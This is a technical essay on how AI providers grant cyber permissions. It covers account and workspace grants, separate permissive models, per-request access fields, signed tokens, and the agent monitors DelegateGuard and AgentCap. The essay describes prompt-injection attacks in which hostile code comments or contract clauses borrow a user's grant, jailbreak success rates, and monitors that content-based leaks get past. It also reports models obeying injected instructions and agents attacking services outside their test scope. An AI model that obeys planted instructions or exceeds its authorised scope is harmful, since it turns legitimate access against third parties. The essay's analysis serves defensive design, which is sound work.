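Suppose the payroll company has assigned its Defense Access to a workspace for its security team. It also sells payroll software with a built-in Claude assistant, which runs from a separate product workspace. The engineer asks Claude to confirm the suspected flaw in the login page. A customer pastes code from that page into the assistant and asks the same thing.

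| Attribute | Where its value comes from | Engineer's request | Customer's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | A classifier's judgement of the conversation | Validating a vulnerability | Validating a vulnerability |
| Tier | Anthropic's record of the organisation | Defense Access | Defense Access |
| Workspace | The credential sent with the request | Security workspace, with the grant | Product workspace, without the grant |
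| Use | The company's own account of its work | Internal | External, not approved |
| Data retention | The workspace's settings | On | On |
| Result | | Default block lifted | Ordinary safeguards apply |

If the safeguards checked only the organisation's tier, they would lift the block for both requests, and an unverified customer would benefit from the engineer's permission. The workspace prevents this even though the two messages are identical.

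The engineer's result is less certain than it appears in the table, because it depends on how the classifier labels her request. Defense Access covers validating vulnerabilities, but developing exploits needs Red Team Access. She wants a program that proves the password check can fail, which could reasonably count as either. If the classifier labels it exploit development, the rule keeps the block in place, even though the account record is correct and she is doing her job.

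Internal use is the hardest attribute to establish. Anthropic's servers can check which workspace a credential belongs to, but they can't observe why someone sent a request, so the workspace serves as evidence of the purpose. Suppose a developer copies the security workspace's credential into the payroll assistant. A customer's request to the assistant now comes from a workspace with the grant. The use is still external, so the safeguards should still refuse the request, but they have little evidence of this beyond any clues in the conversation.

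OpenAI plans for this kind of mistake by telling customers, in its setup instructions, to pause testing if they find a credential from the wrong project in use, or a project that isn't purely internal. It also states that "Enabling a project does not make customer-facing or third-party use acceptable." That makes the limit clear to an administrator, but a filter can't enforce it without information about where the traffic came from.

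As a partial remedy, Hu and colleagues suggest scoring how much confidence each attribute deserves, based on who supplied it, how recent it is and how often someone checks it, and using that score in the decision. In the payroll example, the tier would score highly because Anthropic checked it. The claim of internal use would score lower, and a cautious rule could require better evidence of it before allowing the most dangerous work.

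On a Team plan, every user has the grant, so the workspace condition does not apply. Anthropic tells these organisations not to serve customers from the same account until Anthropic has approved the service or product for external use. Until then, the separation between an organisation's users and its customers depends on the organisation following that instruction.

### What still inherits the grant

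The main objection to account-level permission is that it is ambient authority. Anything that runs under the account inherits the permission, including an agent that has just read a stranger's instructions, as in the case of the malicious code comment.

Defenders of the account record can answer that workspaces and roles already make the grant much less ambient. The payroll assistant and the marketing team's writing tool don't inherit it. A program with credentials for two workspaces can send security work through one and everything else through the other. This resembles the "switching hats" call at Tymshare, though that call switched between the customer's authority and the compiler's.

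The reply is good for work unrelated to security but weaker for security work, which often involves hostile material. Malware analysis, which Defense Access permits, means giving the model code that an attacker wrote. Reviewing an outside library means giving it comments by people the payroll company doesn't know. These tasks need the grant, so the engineer has to do them in the workspace that has it, and an attacker who hides an instruction in the material can then take advantage of her permission.

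The tier limits the damage. Safeguards still block a comment that asks for ransomware, because no tier permits it, and under Defense Access they should also block one that asks for offensive tools. Whoever wrote the comment also needs a way to receive the result, such as getting the agent to post it online. But the tier permits an instruction to validate a flaw in someone else's system, and nothing in the account record distinguishes that instruction from the engineer's own work.

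An administrator could make the units even smaller. Hu and colleagues allow a program to be a subject with its own attributes, so the company could put the agent in a separate workspace with a lower tier than the engineer's. It could also create a workspace for each test. But Hu and colleagues warn of "role explosion", where an organisation that wants fine distinctions ends up with many special-purpose roles that have few members. If the payroll company ran a dozen tests a month, someone would have to set up a dozen workspaces, add the right people and remove the grants afterwards. A malicious comment in the code under test would still inherit the permission for that test.

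## Permission attached to a separate model

A safeguard layer can apply a grant from the account record only if it can look up the record. Filters and routers can do this because they are ordinary programs that a company can connect to a database. The model has no such connection. It computes its answer from its weights and the text it receives, and neither contains the payroll engineer's tier unless the company adds it. Without that information, if she makes a request that the model has learned to refuse, she gets the same refusal as an unverified user.

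The separate models that OpenAI trains for approved customers avoid this problem. Permission lets a customer call a model that refuses less, and that model doesn't have to distinguish the engineer from the stranger because the stranger can't access it.

### How much the model itself refuses

The best evidence for a separate model is OpenAI's August 2026 post introducing its two Daybreak tiers. Daybreak Blue lifts only the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, while Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber by training Sol further to refuse less and to perform better on specialised tasks such as finding unknown vulnerabilities.

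Daybreak Blue made almost no difference on the harder requests, which come from an internal OpenAI test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The score is the share of requests a model completes, and OpenAI ran every model at its highest publicly available reasoning level. In September, OpenAI reported a result for GPT-6 Astra on the same test.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
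|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Daybreak Blue | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The filters can't explain the 93-point gap between Sol with Daybreak Blue and GPT-5.6-Cyber, so nearly all of it must come from training.

GPT-5.5-Cyber shows how hard it is to adjust a trained refusal. OpenAI had trained the model to be permissive, yet it left more than four in ten requests uncompleted, and security researchers complained of persistent refusals. It also refused to write a tool for decrypting Chrome's cookies, which GPT-5.6-Cyber later provided. To loosen a trained refusal, a company has to train a model, measure the result and perhaps train again.

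OpenAI designed the test to measure how far GPT-5.6-Cyber reduces refusals, so it concentrates on work that the general model declines. Sol's 98% refusal rate therefore doesn't show how often it refuses security teams' requests overall. With Daybreak Blue, both Sol and Astra completed all the requests in OpenAI's tests of finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. On red-teaming, which means imitating an attacker to test defences, removing the filters raised Sol's completion rate from 8% to 66% and Astra's from 7.4% to 76.9%. A defender who mostly patches software may never need the second model, while a penetration tester probably will.

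The test also measures only how willing a model is to help. A model that never refused would score close to 100%, and OpenAI's post doesn't report how often GPT-5.6-Cyber declines requests it should decline. The 95% score is therefore evidence that training can remove refusals, but not that it removed only the unwanted ones.

### From GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released the first model in this line, GPT-5.4-Cyber, on April 14, 2026, and described it as a variant "trained to be cyber-permissive" (Willison, 2026). According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026), it could do things the standard version couldn't, including binary reverse engineering, the analysis of compiled software.

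GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists binary reverse engineering among the tasks that the general model, GPT-5.5, now does for verified users with OpenAI's filters relaxed. So the work that needs a separate model changes from one release to the next.

That post also compares the models on two requests. The first asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. Under ordinary safeguards, either a filter stopped the request or GPT-5.5 offered a harmless alternative, such as a program that checks which version is installed. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit. The second request was to run the exploit against a named live website. GPT-5.5 declined this even with trusted access,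 but GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to do it and tested it on a local copy of the vulnerable software.

OpenAI said it had trained this first preview mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. CyberMaterial reported that an improved version went to about 30 partners in June. That version raised the success rate at reproducing known vulnerabilities from 81.8% to 85.6%.

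The newest model is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI based on Astra and released on November 5. OpenAI first offered it to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if the wrong people got it (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). OpenAI says it beats Astra on most cyber tasks. Irregular, an outside security lab, found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber did better (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*).

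Anthropic has also restricted whole models, but for a different reason. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) notes that Anthropic released Claude Mythos to the cybersecurity industry a week before GPT-5.4-Cyber came out. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because it was so good at hacking. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly because it was more willing to help than a model of similar ability that the public already had.

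The difference matters if someone gets past the safeguards. When the public model lacks an ability, tricking it gains an attacker little. Sol has much of GPT-5.6-Cyber's ability but mostly declines to use it. On ExploitBench, a test of turning a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard limit of 300 turns. Someone who got past both Sol's refusals and the filters would have most of what Daybreak Red protects. In OpenAI's test of a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat refusals, Sol refused 59% and Astra 91.5%.

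### A tier that customers call by name

In August, OpenAI also turned the tiers into model names. An API customer could send a request to gpt-daybreak-blue or gpt-daybreak-red, and the service would route it to the model behind that alias. AWS's *Daybreak Red* similarly lists the product for cloud customers as "Daybreak Red: GPT-5.6 Cyber".

According to OpenAI, the red alias stood for gpt-5.6-cyber, a separate model. The blue alias stood for gpt-5.6-sol, the ordinary model, and an approved customer could use either name. So the permission for Blue was still in the project's settings, and the alias was only a label.

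Anyone can type gpt-daybreak-red, so neither alias works as a credential. The service still has to check whether the project making the request has been granted access. In the access matrix, the model is a resource with its own list of permitted callers, so this arrangement is an access control list, not a capability.

As with separate workspaces, the customer can keep the permission away from most work. The engineer can set her tools to call the general model by default and choose the Cyber model only for jobs that need it. But if she gets tired of refusals and makes the Cyber model her default, everything she runs has the permission again. When she uses the Cyber model to review an outside library, any malicious comment in the library also reaches the permissive model.

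An alias also lets OpenAI replace the model without customers changing their software. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* lists the alias gpt-daybreak-red-latest, with gpt-5.6-cyber as its default version. But customers with GPT-5.5-Cyber needed a new approval for Daybreak Red. Only selected Red customers could use GPT-6 Cyber when it first came out, so most customers who held the tier in November did not yet have its best model.

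### Why the user can't simply tell the model

The simplest alternative to a second model would be for the engineer to write "I am authorised to test this system" in her request, but an attacker could copy that sentence.

How much a claim like this should count depends on how often each group makes it:

> odds that the user is authorised, after the claim = odds before the claim × (share of authorised users who make it ÷ share of attackers who make it)

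Suppose nine authorised users send a certain request for every attacker who does. If adding a sentence that claims permission unlocks an exploit, practically everyone in both groups will add it, so the odds that a sender who includes it is authorised are still about nine to one. An identity check is better evidence because attackers find it harder to pass.

This is the central argument of *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025). Safety training makes models respond to context, but they infer that context from text the user supplied, and attackers have fooled them by inventing it. The engineer's session could include a stranger's code comment with the same claim, so even a model that trusted her completely would have no good reason to believe everything in the session.

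However, a user's text can safely narrow what a model does. If the engineer writes that the test covers only the login page, acting on that statement gives nobody extra access. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope a researcher sets. To test this, it gave the model a difficult assignment and made the supporting services around it easy to break into. Attacking any of those services counted as a violation. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07% of runs and GPT-5.6-Cyber in 5.51%. With instructions, GPT-6 Cyber had no violations. This training helps prevent an agent from exceeding its scope, but it doesn't stop a thief from naming a victim's server as the scope.

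### Telling the model through a protected channel

The company could tell the model about the grant itself. It might work like this:

1. The service identifies the engineer's account and looks up her tier.
2. It adds a statement of the tier to a part of the model's input that customers can't write to.
3. The model, having trained on pairs of identical requests with and without that statement, answers if the statement is there and declines if it isn't.
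4. If the same statement appears anywhere else, such as in the engineer's message or a file, the model treats it as ordinary text.

The second step could not use the instructions that software developers write for a model, because those developers are customers too. The company would need a channel that only it could use.

Parts of this already exist. OpenAI trained Astra to apply a stricter cyber boundary for suspicious accounts, and stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and romantic roleplay when a user is known or predicted to be under 18. OpenAI describes what these settings do but not how the model receives the signal.

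Both settings make the model stricter, so a suspicious user who defeats the strict cyber boundary gets what ordinary customers have. A setting that loosened the model would be riskier, because an ordinary user who could imitate a Daybreak Red statement would get a model that helps with nearly everything on OpenAI's advanced test.

An OpenAI test gives some evidence of how well a model could resist such imitation. It checks whether users can override higher-ranking instructions, and Astra resisted in 99.99% of cases. This is encouraging, but attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of working, someone who made 10,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, though account monitoring might stop them long before that. The test also didn't involve forged grants, which might be easier or harder to resist than the attacks OpenAI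 tried.

A separate model doesn't have this weakness. When an unapproved customer calls gpt-5.6-cyber, ordinary software rejects the call, however the request is worded. Wybitul also objects that building outside context into safety training would probably be more opaque and less modular than giving it to filters. If a filter wrongly blocks the engineer, the company can look up which tier the filter received, whereas nobody may be able to say why a model refused despite the statement.

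### A module that triggers the check

Wybitul proposes another way to avoid a second model. He would store sensitive knowledge in specialist modules inside a single model, and have the service check the user's authorization whenever one of them switches on. His example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. It could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone trying to make a virus harder for the immune system to detect. The check has five steps:

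1. The model begins to answer, because its training has made it helpful.
2. As it processes the question, it activates its virology module, which contains the knowledge it needs.
3. A mechanism outside the model detects the activation.
4. That mechanism looks in the company's database to see whether the user may have virology knowledge.
5. If not, the mechanism stops the model. If so, the answer continues.

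This would solve the problem of the trained refusal by removing that refusal for virology. The model's use of the module would signal that the subject had come up. Software with access to the account record, rather than the model, would then decide whether to refuse.

Wybitul suggests building the modules by combining two existing methods, UNDO and gradient routing. The developer first makes a model unlearn the sensitive knowledge, then trains a new model to imitate it and adds a small module for each sensitive subject. When the training material is about virology, only the virology module's weights change, so the knowledge should collect there. The developer also trains the model to activate a module only when the subject calls for it.

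If this worked, it would be hard to evade. An attacker can sometimes word a request so that an outside filter misses it but the more capable model can still interpret it. An attacker who kept the module from activating would also lose access to the knowledge inside it.

But nobody has shown that this method works. Wybitul calls it "entirely theoretical" and says that none of his three options (the others are separate models and outside filters) has been tested for sorting answers into risk categories. He also cites research in which unlearning often hid knowledge without removing it, and any virology knowledge left in the main model would be available without a check. Cybersecurity may be an especially poor fit. The engineer's exploit depends on knowing how login pages, passwords and web servers work, and the model needs the same knowledge to write an ordinary login page. Much everyday programming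 would trigger the check if this knowledge went into the module, but without it the module might contain too little for the check to stop an attacker.

Wybitul gives only one numerical estimate, which is of how much verification would inconvenience users. From Claude usage data, he calculates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The same requirement for programming questions would surely affect a much larger share.

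### What a second model costs

Permission to use a model covers anything the model will do. When GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack on a live website, the request included no information about who owned the site. The only evidence of permission was the user's access to the model, which would have been the same for any other target.

Finer permissions would need more models. Anthropic has three cyber tiers as well as ordinary access, so giving each level its own model would take four models. Adding a single biology permission would double that to eight, because a customer could have it at any of the four levels. Wybitul rejects separate models as impractical because a company might have to train and maintain dozens. OpenAI has avoided this so far by using separate models only for its highest cyber tier and handling other differences with filters.

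A developer that offers even one extra model has to keep it up to date with its main models. Astra came out on September 3 and GPT-6 Cyber nine weeks later. During those nine weeks, a Daybreak Red customer could choose Astra, which completed 3.5% of the advanced requests, or the older GPT-5.6-Cyber, which answered nearly all of them. Each model also needs some safeguards of its own. OpenAI trains separate activation classifiers for every model because the internal patterns they read differ between models.

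The permissive model may be worse at other parts of the job. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. The engineer has to convince her colleagues that the flaw is real, so she might do best to have GPT-5.6-Cyber write the exploit and Sol write the report. She may also have to rewrite her nightly scanning script, because Daybreak Red doesn't support batch processing or OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface.

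A separate model lets a company add conditions that would be too strict to impose on all users. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from networks that OpenAI has approved, so a stolen key won't work from any other network. Outsiders may still get into a restricted model, but they have to get past more than a login.

Finally, the filters around a permissive model can still block the work it was trained to do. In principle, they could use the model's name to identify the customer's tier, because only approved customers can call it. Even so, OpenAI tells customers to confirm that their access is set up correctly and then contact support if they get an error labelled cyber_policy while using a Cyber model they have permission for. The engineer can use the label to distinguish a block by a safeguard around the model from a trained refusal, which arrives as an answer in which the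 model declines. If a router sends her request to a fallback model, she loses the permission altogether, because only the model she chose was trained to refuse less.

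## Permission sent with each request

An account-level grant covers whatever runs in the account or workspace, and permission to call a separate model covers whatever the customer sends to that model. Under a third design, each request identifies the grant it uses and includes proof that the sender may use it. A request that doesn't identify a grant gets the ordinary safeguards.

The best argument for this design is that it prevents anything from running with raised permission by accident. The engineer's exploit request invokes her cyber grant, but her emails and the payroll assistant don't, so a mistake in the workspace settings exposes less. Because the statement travels with the request, the input classifier, the router and the output classifier can all read it instead of each looking up the account and perhaps finding an old copy. The company's logs then show which requests used the grant,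 which helps anyone investigating misuse later.

### OpenAI's Daybreak setting

OpenAI adopted part of this design in autumn 2026. After an administrator enables Daybreak for a role or project, someone still has to turn it on for the request itself. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user does this with a toggle that is off by default, or by typing /daybreak in the command-line version.

Programs that call the API use a field named access_programs.cyber. According to OpenAI's *WebSocket events*, a reference page for developers, the field accepts three values: standard, daybreak_blue and daybreak_red. If a request needs a level that the project doesn't have, the API returns a 403 error, the usual web code for "forbidden".

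If a program leaves the field out, the result depends on the model. OpenAI assigns some models to a Blue or Red cyber tier. A request to a Blue-tier model runs with Daybreak Blue if the project has it, and otherwise usually runs with the ordinary safeguards. A Red-tier model always requires authorization. OpenAI describes the older default as the highest Daybreak tier available, so an old script could keep its raised permission without specifying it.

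The default changed with GPT-6.1 Terra, the general-purpose model covered in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 26, 2026). A request to Terra that leaves the field out gets standard safeguards, even if the project has Daybreak Red. Under the old default, if a developer copied the security project's key into the payroll assistant, every customer's message could run with the engineer's grant. On Terra, those messages get standard safeguards unless the developer also copied the line that sets the field.

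The field also separates the tier from the model. OpenAI's August aliases had combined the two in one name. Selecting `daybreak_red` doesn't switch a request to GPT-6 Cyber or give access to it. For GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI tells customers to send `daybreak_blue` even if their organisation has Red. Customers can also send `standard` to keep the ordinary refusals for one request in a project that has a grant.

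### How far the setting is a capability

Like the August aliases, the field names an access level without proving that the sender is entitled to it. The API checks the project that the API key belongs to before honouring the request for that level. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* limits a Daybreak Blue approval to a particular person or service, workspace or project, model and product, and OpenAI keeps the record of the approval and its limits. The design is therefore still an access control list, with an added field for selecting a level.

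The selector removes some ambient authority because the program specifies which permission it is using, much as Tymshare's compiler did after the "switching hats" fix. But a program can set the permission once and keep using it for every later request. OpenAI lets Codex users put daybreak=true in a configuration, where it is easy to forget. In OpenAI's Agents API, the developer selects the access level for a whole session, so a request prompted by a malicious comment gets that level too.

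The API key is closer to a capability, since a program that presents it usually needs no other proof, but it grants access to everything the project may do. Neither the key nor the field specifies the login page, the owner who agreed to the test, or the test's end date. OpenAI states that Trusted Access doesn't configure the "engagement scope". It tells developers to check each sensitive tool call against the approved scope themselves, and to block the call if the check is unavailable.

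Even the effect of the access level depends on the model and the organisation. According to OpenAI, the exception that gives Blue users in a Red-approved organisation reduced refusals covers GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI may consider the exception safe because a Red organisation has passed a separate review. But a safeguard that receives only "Daybreak Blue" must also check the model and look up the organisation's approval to apply the right setting.

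### Tokens that the holder can narrow

A signed token can contain both the missing details and the proof. One well-known design is the macaroon, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in a 2014 paper on authorization in cloud services. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions and a signature.

The signature uses HMAC, a standard function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the key. The issuer starts with a secret key *K* and signs the identifier. Each condition *c* then gets its own signature, with the previous signature as the key:

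> *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)
>
> *s*ₙ = HMAC(*s*ₙ₋₁, *c*ₙ)

The token includes only the last signature. Suppose OpenAI issued the engineer a macaroon with the signature *s*₁ and one condition, that the tier is Daybreak Blue. She wants to lend it to a script for the afternoon, so she adds a second condition, that the time is before 18:00. She can compute *s*₂ from *s*₁ and the new condition without contacting OpenAI. She then gives the script the token with *s*₂ in place of *s*₁.

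The script can add more conditions, but it can't remove the time limit, because it would need *s*₁, which it can't recover from *s*₂. When the script sends the token to OpenAI, OpenAI recomputes the whole chain from *K*, compares the result with the signature it received, and checks that every condition holds. Every condition must hold, so adding one can only narrow the permission. Passing on a permission in narrower form is called attenuation.

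A macaroon can also require a third party to confirm a condition. For example, it could require a signed statement from the owner of the system under test, which the engineer would send with the token. That would be better evidence than the customer's word, but someone would still have to verify that the signer owns the system.

A company using macaroons in an AI service wouldn't want to give *K* to every safeguard, because anyone who has *K* can issue new tokens as well as check old ones. One gateway could check tokens for all the safeguards instead. A macaroon also can't limit how many times people pass it on, because anyone who has it can copy it. To enforce such a limit, the gateway would have to approve each transfer and record who holds the new token.

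### One token, from gateway to model

Suppose OpenAI issued tokens of this kind, and the engineer wanted her coding agent to use GPT-6 Sol to confirm the flaw in the login page. She already has a token for the test. Before starting the agent, she asks the gateway to make a narrower token for it.

| Field | Engineer's token | Agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The engineer | Her coding agent |
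| Tier | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Blue |
| Purpose | payroll/login-page | payroll/login-page/confirm-flaw |
| Expiry | 18:00 today | 15:00 today |
| Delegation depth (transfers left) | 1 | 0 |

The purpose is a path, like the location of a file. The gateway can confirm that the agent's purpose falls within the engineer's by checking that one path begins with the other. The agent then sends its request for a program that proves the flaw is real:

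1. The gateway checks the signature and the time, confirms that the sender is the agent, and makes sure nobody has revoked either token. It then attaches the verified fields to the request and discards any tier that the agent has written in for itself.
2. The input classifier reads the request and labels it as validating a vulnerability. Daybreak Blue covers this work, and the code comes from the login page, so the classifier lets it through.
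3. The router reads the same fields and sends the request to GPT-6 Sol. If it has to use a fallback model, it passes the fields along so that the safeguards around that model can apply the grant too.
4. The model receives the request, with a statement of the tier if the company has a protected channel for one. The token can't override a trained refusal, so the model may still decline.

Suppose the agent finds a code comment containing a request for an exploit against another company's server. The tier may cover that type of work, but the target is outside the purpose, which gives the classifier a reason to block the request that the account record wouldn't provide. The classifier still has to recognise that the server belongs to someone else. The token would permit an exploit against the login page itself. If the agent tries to pass its permission to a second agent, the gateway blocks the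 attempt because the agent has no transfers left.

### DelegateGuard

In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system of this kind for agents that delegate work to other agents. In their main example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a confidential contract, and the assistant delegates the formatting to a second agent. The contract contains a malicious clause instructing the reader to send the confidential terms to an outside web address. The second agent may obey, but a separate program called a reference monitor checks every action before it happens.

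The monitor keeps a table of grants. Each grant has the form

⟨*h*, *p*, *L*, *O*, *S*, *d*, *r*⟩

where *h* is the holder and *p* the purpose. *L* is a set of labels for the kinds of data the holder may move, such as "confidential contract". *O* is the set of permitted operations, *S* is the set of permitted destinations, *d* is how many more times the grant can be passed down, and *r* records whether someone has revoked it. The monitor allows an action only if the actor is the holder, the action's purpose is within *p*, its data, operation and destination are in the permitted sets, and neither the grant nor any grant above it has been revoked.

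An agent can create a grant for another agent if the new one meets these conditions:

*p*′ is within *p*, *L*′ ⊆ *L*, *O*′ ⊆ *O*, *S*′ ⊆ *S*, *d*′ < *d*

In the contract example, the formatting agent may send text only to the user, so the monitor blocks it from sending text to the outside address. The assistant couldn't have added that address to the formatting agent's grant because the assistant's own grant doesn't include it.

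Tran-Truong and colleagues set up 45 attacks across email, calendar, contract, code review and customer record tasks. The attacks were meant to make a model send data outside, create a wider grant of permission or act after the task had been cancelled. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, attempted what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, and the monitor blocked every attempt. The researchers acknowledge that any correct implementation of the rules would have blocked these actions, so the result mostly shows how readily these models follow a stranger's instructions.

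They also ran longer conversations in which Qwen could see why the monitor had refused and try again. The monitor cut the number of attacked runs that leaked data from 38 of 45 to nine, and the agents still completed all 45 of the matching harmless runs.

A harder test had 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the permissions the agent already had. Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard with four alternatives:

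- With no restrictions, 18 attacks leaked data.
- A fixed list of permitted destinations for each task let three through.
- A system that tracked data labels but not who held a permission also let three through.
- A monitor that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of five harmless tasks.

DelegateGuard let through the same three leaks as the fixed list and blocked no harmless tasks, so on leakage alone it was no better than a much simpler defence. It did better in ten other cases, blocking all of them when the list blocked none. In five, an agent acted after its task had been cancelled. In the other five, an agent sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. This is a small sample, chosen to test rules that a list of destinations can't express, but cancelled tasks and data sent in error are ordinary problems in real systems.

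The monitor relies on another program or a person to set the first grant correctly. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside address to that grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 original attacks succeeded.

### Why a permitted destination can still leak

The leaks that remained in these tests came from code review, where the agent's job is to post a comment that the public can read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor can prevent such leaks if it ignores what a message contains and how long it is. The argument is short:

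1. The monitor decides from the holder, purpose, data labels, operation, destination and chain of grants.
2. Take a destination that an active grant permits and that outsiders can read. The monitor allows a harmless message to go there.
3. Replace the harmless text with a secret and leave everything else the same.
4. The monitor receives the same information as before, so it makes the same decision. The message goes out, and an outsider reads the secret.

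The result follows almost directly from the assumption that the monitor ignores content, but it is still useful because it shows where a second kind of check is necessary. Tran-Truong and colleagues tried 84 more attacks in three other tasks with publicly visible destinations, and 36 leaked. When they treated every permitted destination as private, none leaked.

The same reasoning applies to cyber grants. Suppose the engineer's agent may post review comments on the public page of the outside library it is checking. A malicious comment in the library can contain an instruction to post a working exploit on that page, and a token that permits review comments would allow the agent to do so. Similarly, a safeguard that checks only the tier and purpose treats a harmless version checker and a working exploit alike when the model includes either in its answers to her. Classifiers that read the content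 are still needed, even if every token is correct.

### AgentCap

Unlike DelegateGuard, *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) takes into account where the values in an action came from. The system sits between an agent and its tools. For each tool call, the agent declares an intent from a fixed list. A policy engine checks the call and, if it passes, issues a signed token for that action, resource, agent and session. A gateway then checks the token before the tool runs.

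In the banking example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent must have checked the balance first, and the recipient must appear in a source that the policy trusts, such as the user's own instructions. If a stranger has hidden an account number in a transaction record, the engine refuses to send money to it unless the number also appears in a trusted source. The declared intent is weaker protection, because the model that supplies it may already be following the stranger's instructions.

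When one agent passes a token to another in AgentCap, the action and resource stay the same. The new token can't allow more calls or last longer than the original, and it must allow fewer further transfers. AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% of its current value whenever the agent does something suspicious. The first incident lowers the score to 0.56. The second lowers it to 0.392, and the agent loses its permission to change anything. The third lowers it to 0.274, and the agent loses all its permissions.

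The system signs its tokens with a public-key method, so a safeguard can check one without having the secret needed to issue more. This avoids sharing *K* among several safeguards.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo (949 attacks) and InjecAgent (1,054 attacks), two standard sets of attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

| Test and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
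|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% |

Without any attack, task completion fell by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Progent is a similar system in which a model writes the access rules for each task. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it stopped about the same share of attacks as AgentCap, but agents using it completed only 59.64% of tasks under attack. Progent often limited a tool to values that the model had predicted, so it blocked legitimate calls with other values.

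These are large improvements, but the test conditions favoured AgentCap in some ways. The researchers wrote a policy for each set of tools by hand, and they ran each condition only once. They fixed the policies before the tests and didn't write rules for particular attacks, but they haven't yet tested AgentCap against attackers who know how it works and adapt to it.

AgentCap also doesn't stop attacks that only aim to make the model write something, because it checks only tool calls. The results are therefore less informative about cyber grants, since an attacker who borrows one usually wants text, such as a working exploit. To protect a grant with AgentCap's method, an AI company would have to require a token for writing an exploit and rely on a classifier to recognise when the model was writing one.

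### The work of asking each time

Stating a grant in every request makes more work for customers. The engineer's nightly scanning script ran unchanged under an account-level grant, but on Terra it needs a new line of code. It must also use OpenAI's Responses API, because OpenAI always applies standard safeguards to Terra on the older Chat Completions interface. Codex users need a recent version to get the toggle. If the engineer uses another company's tool, she may have to wait for that company to support the field.

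Only customers with grants have this burden, since everyone else can leave the field out. Full tokens would require much more work, because someone would have to define the purposes and decide which agent may do what. The computing time is small by comparison. AgentCap takes about 67 microseconds to issue a token and 80 to check one.

People will also forget to turn the permission on. OpenAI warns that an ordinary reply from Terra doesn't confirm that Daybreak is enabled. The engineer may ask for help with the login page, get a cautious answer and assume that the model can't do better. If the request named no level and the API fell back to standard safeguards, the response reports `null`. If the customer chose standard safeguards, it reports `standard`. A program can check for `null`, but a person reading the answer probably won't.

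Naming the level is safer, because requesting one that the project lacks should produce an error. But an accepted level may still have no effect, as when a Blue user selects Blue on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI suggests testing the setup by asking for a local demonstration of a known flaw in React, though a refusal could mean either that the setting is wrong or that the grant doesn't cover the work.

For someone working at a keyboard, forgetting to turn the grant on seems safer than forgetting to turn it off. She can change the setting and repeat the request, whereas a grant left on by accident can be misused through whatever her agent reads next. The choice is harder for scheduled scripts, because a weak result may go unnoticed for weeks.

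Revoking permission can take longer with signed tokens than with an account record, because a safeguard that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a revoked token until it expires. DelegateGuard looks up every grant in a central table, so cancelling the engineer's grant also stops her agent. AgentCap's gateway also checks for revocation. Both systems therefore need an up-to-date record that the gateway can reach, and they lose part of the advantage of a token that can be verified without a lookup.

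Short token lifetimes reduce the problem. Changes to OpenAI's project settings can take about 15 minutes, so a token that expires after 15 minutes would be no slower to revoke, even without a central check. The engineer's software would need 32 such tokens in an eight-hour day, or 960 if each lasted 30 seconds. At AgentCap's speed, all 960 would take less than a tenth of a second of computing, plus the time to request each one over the network.

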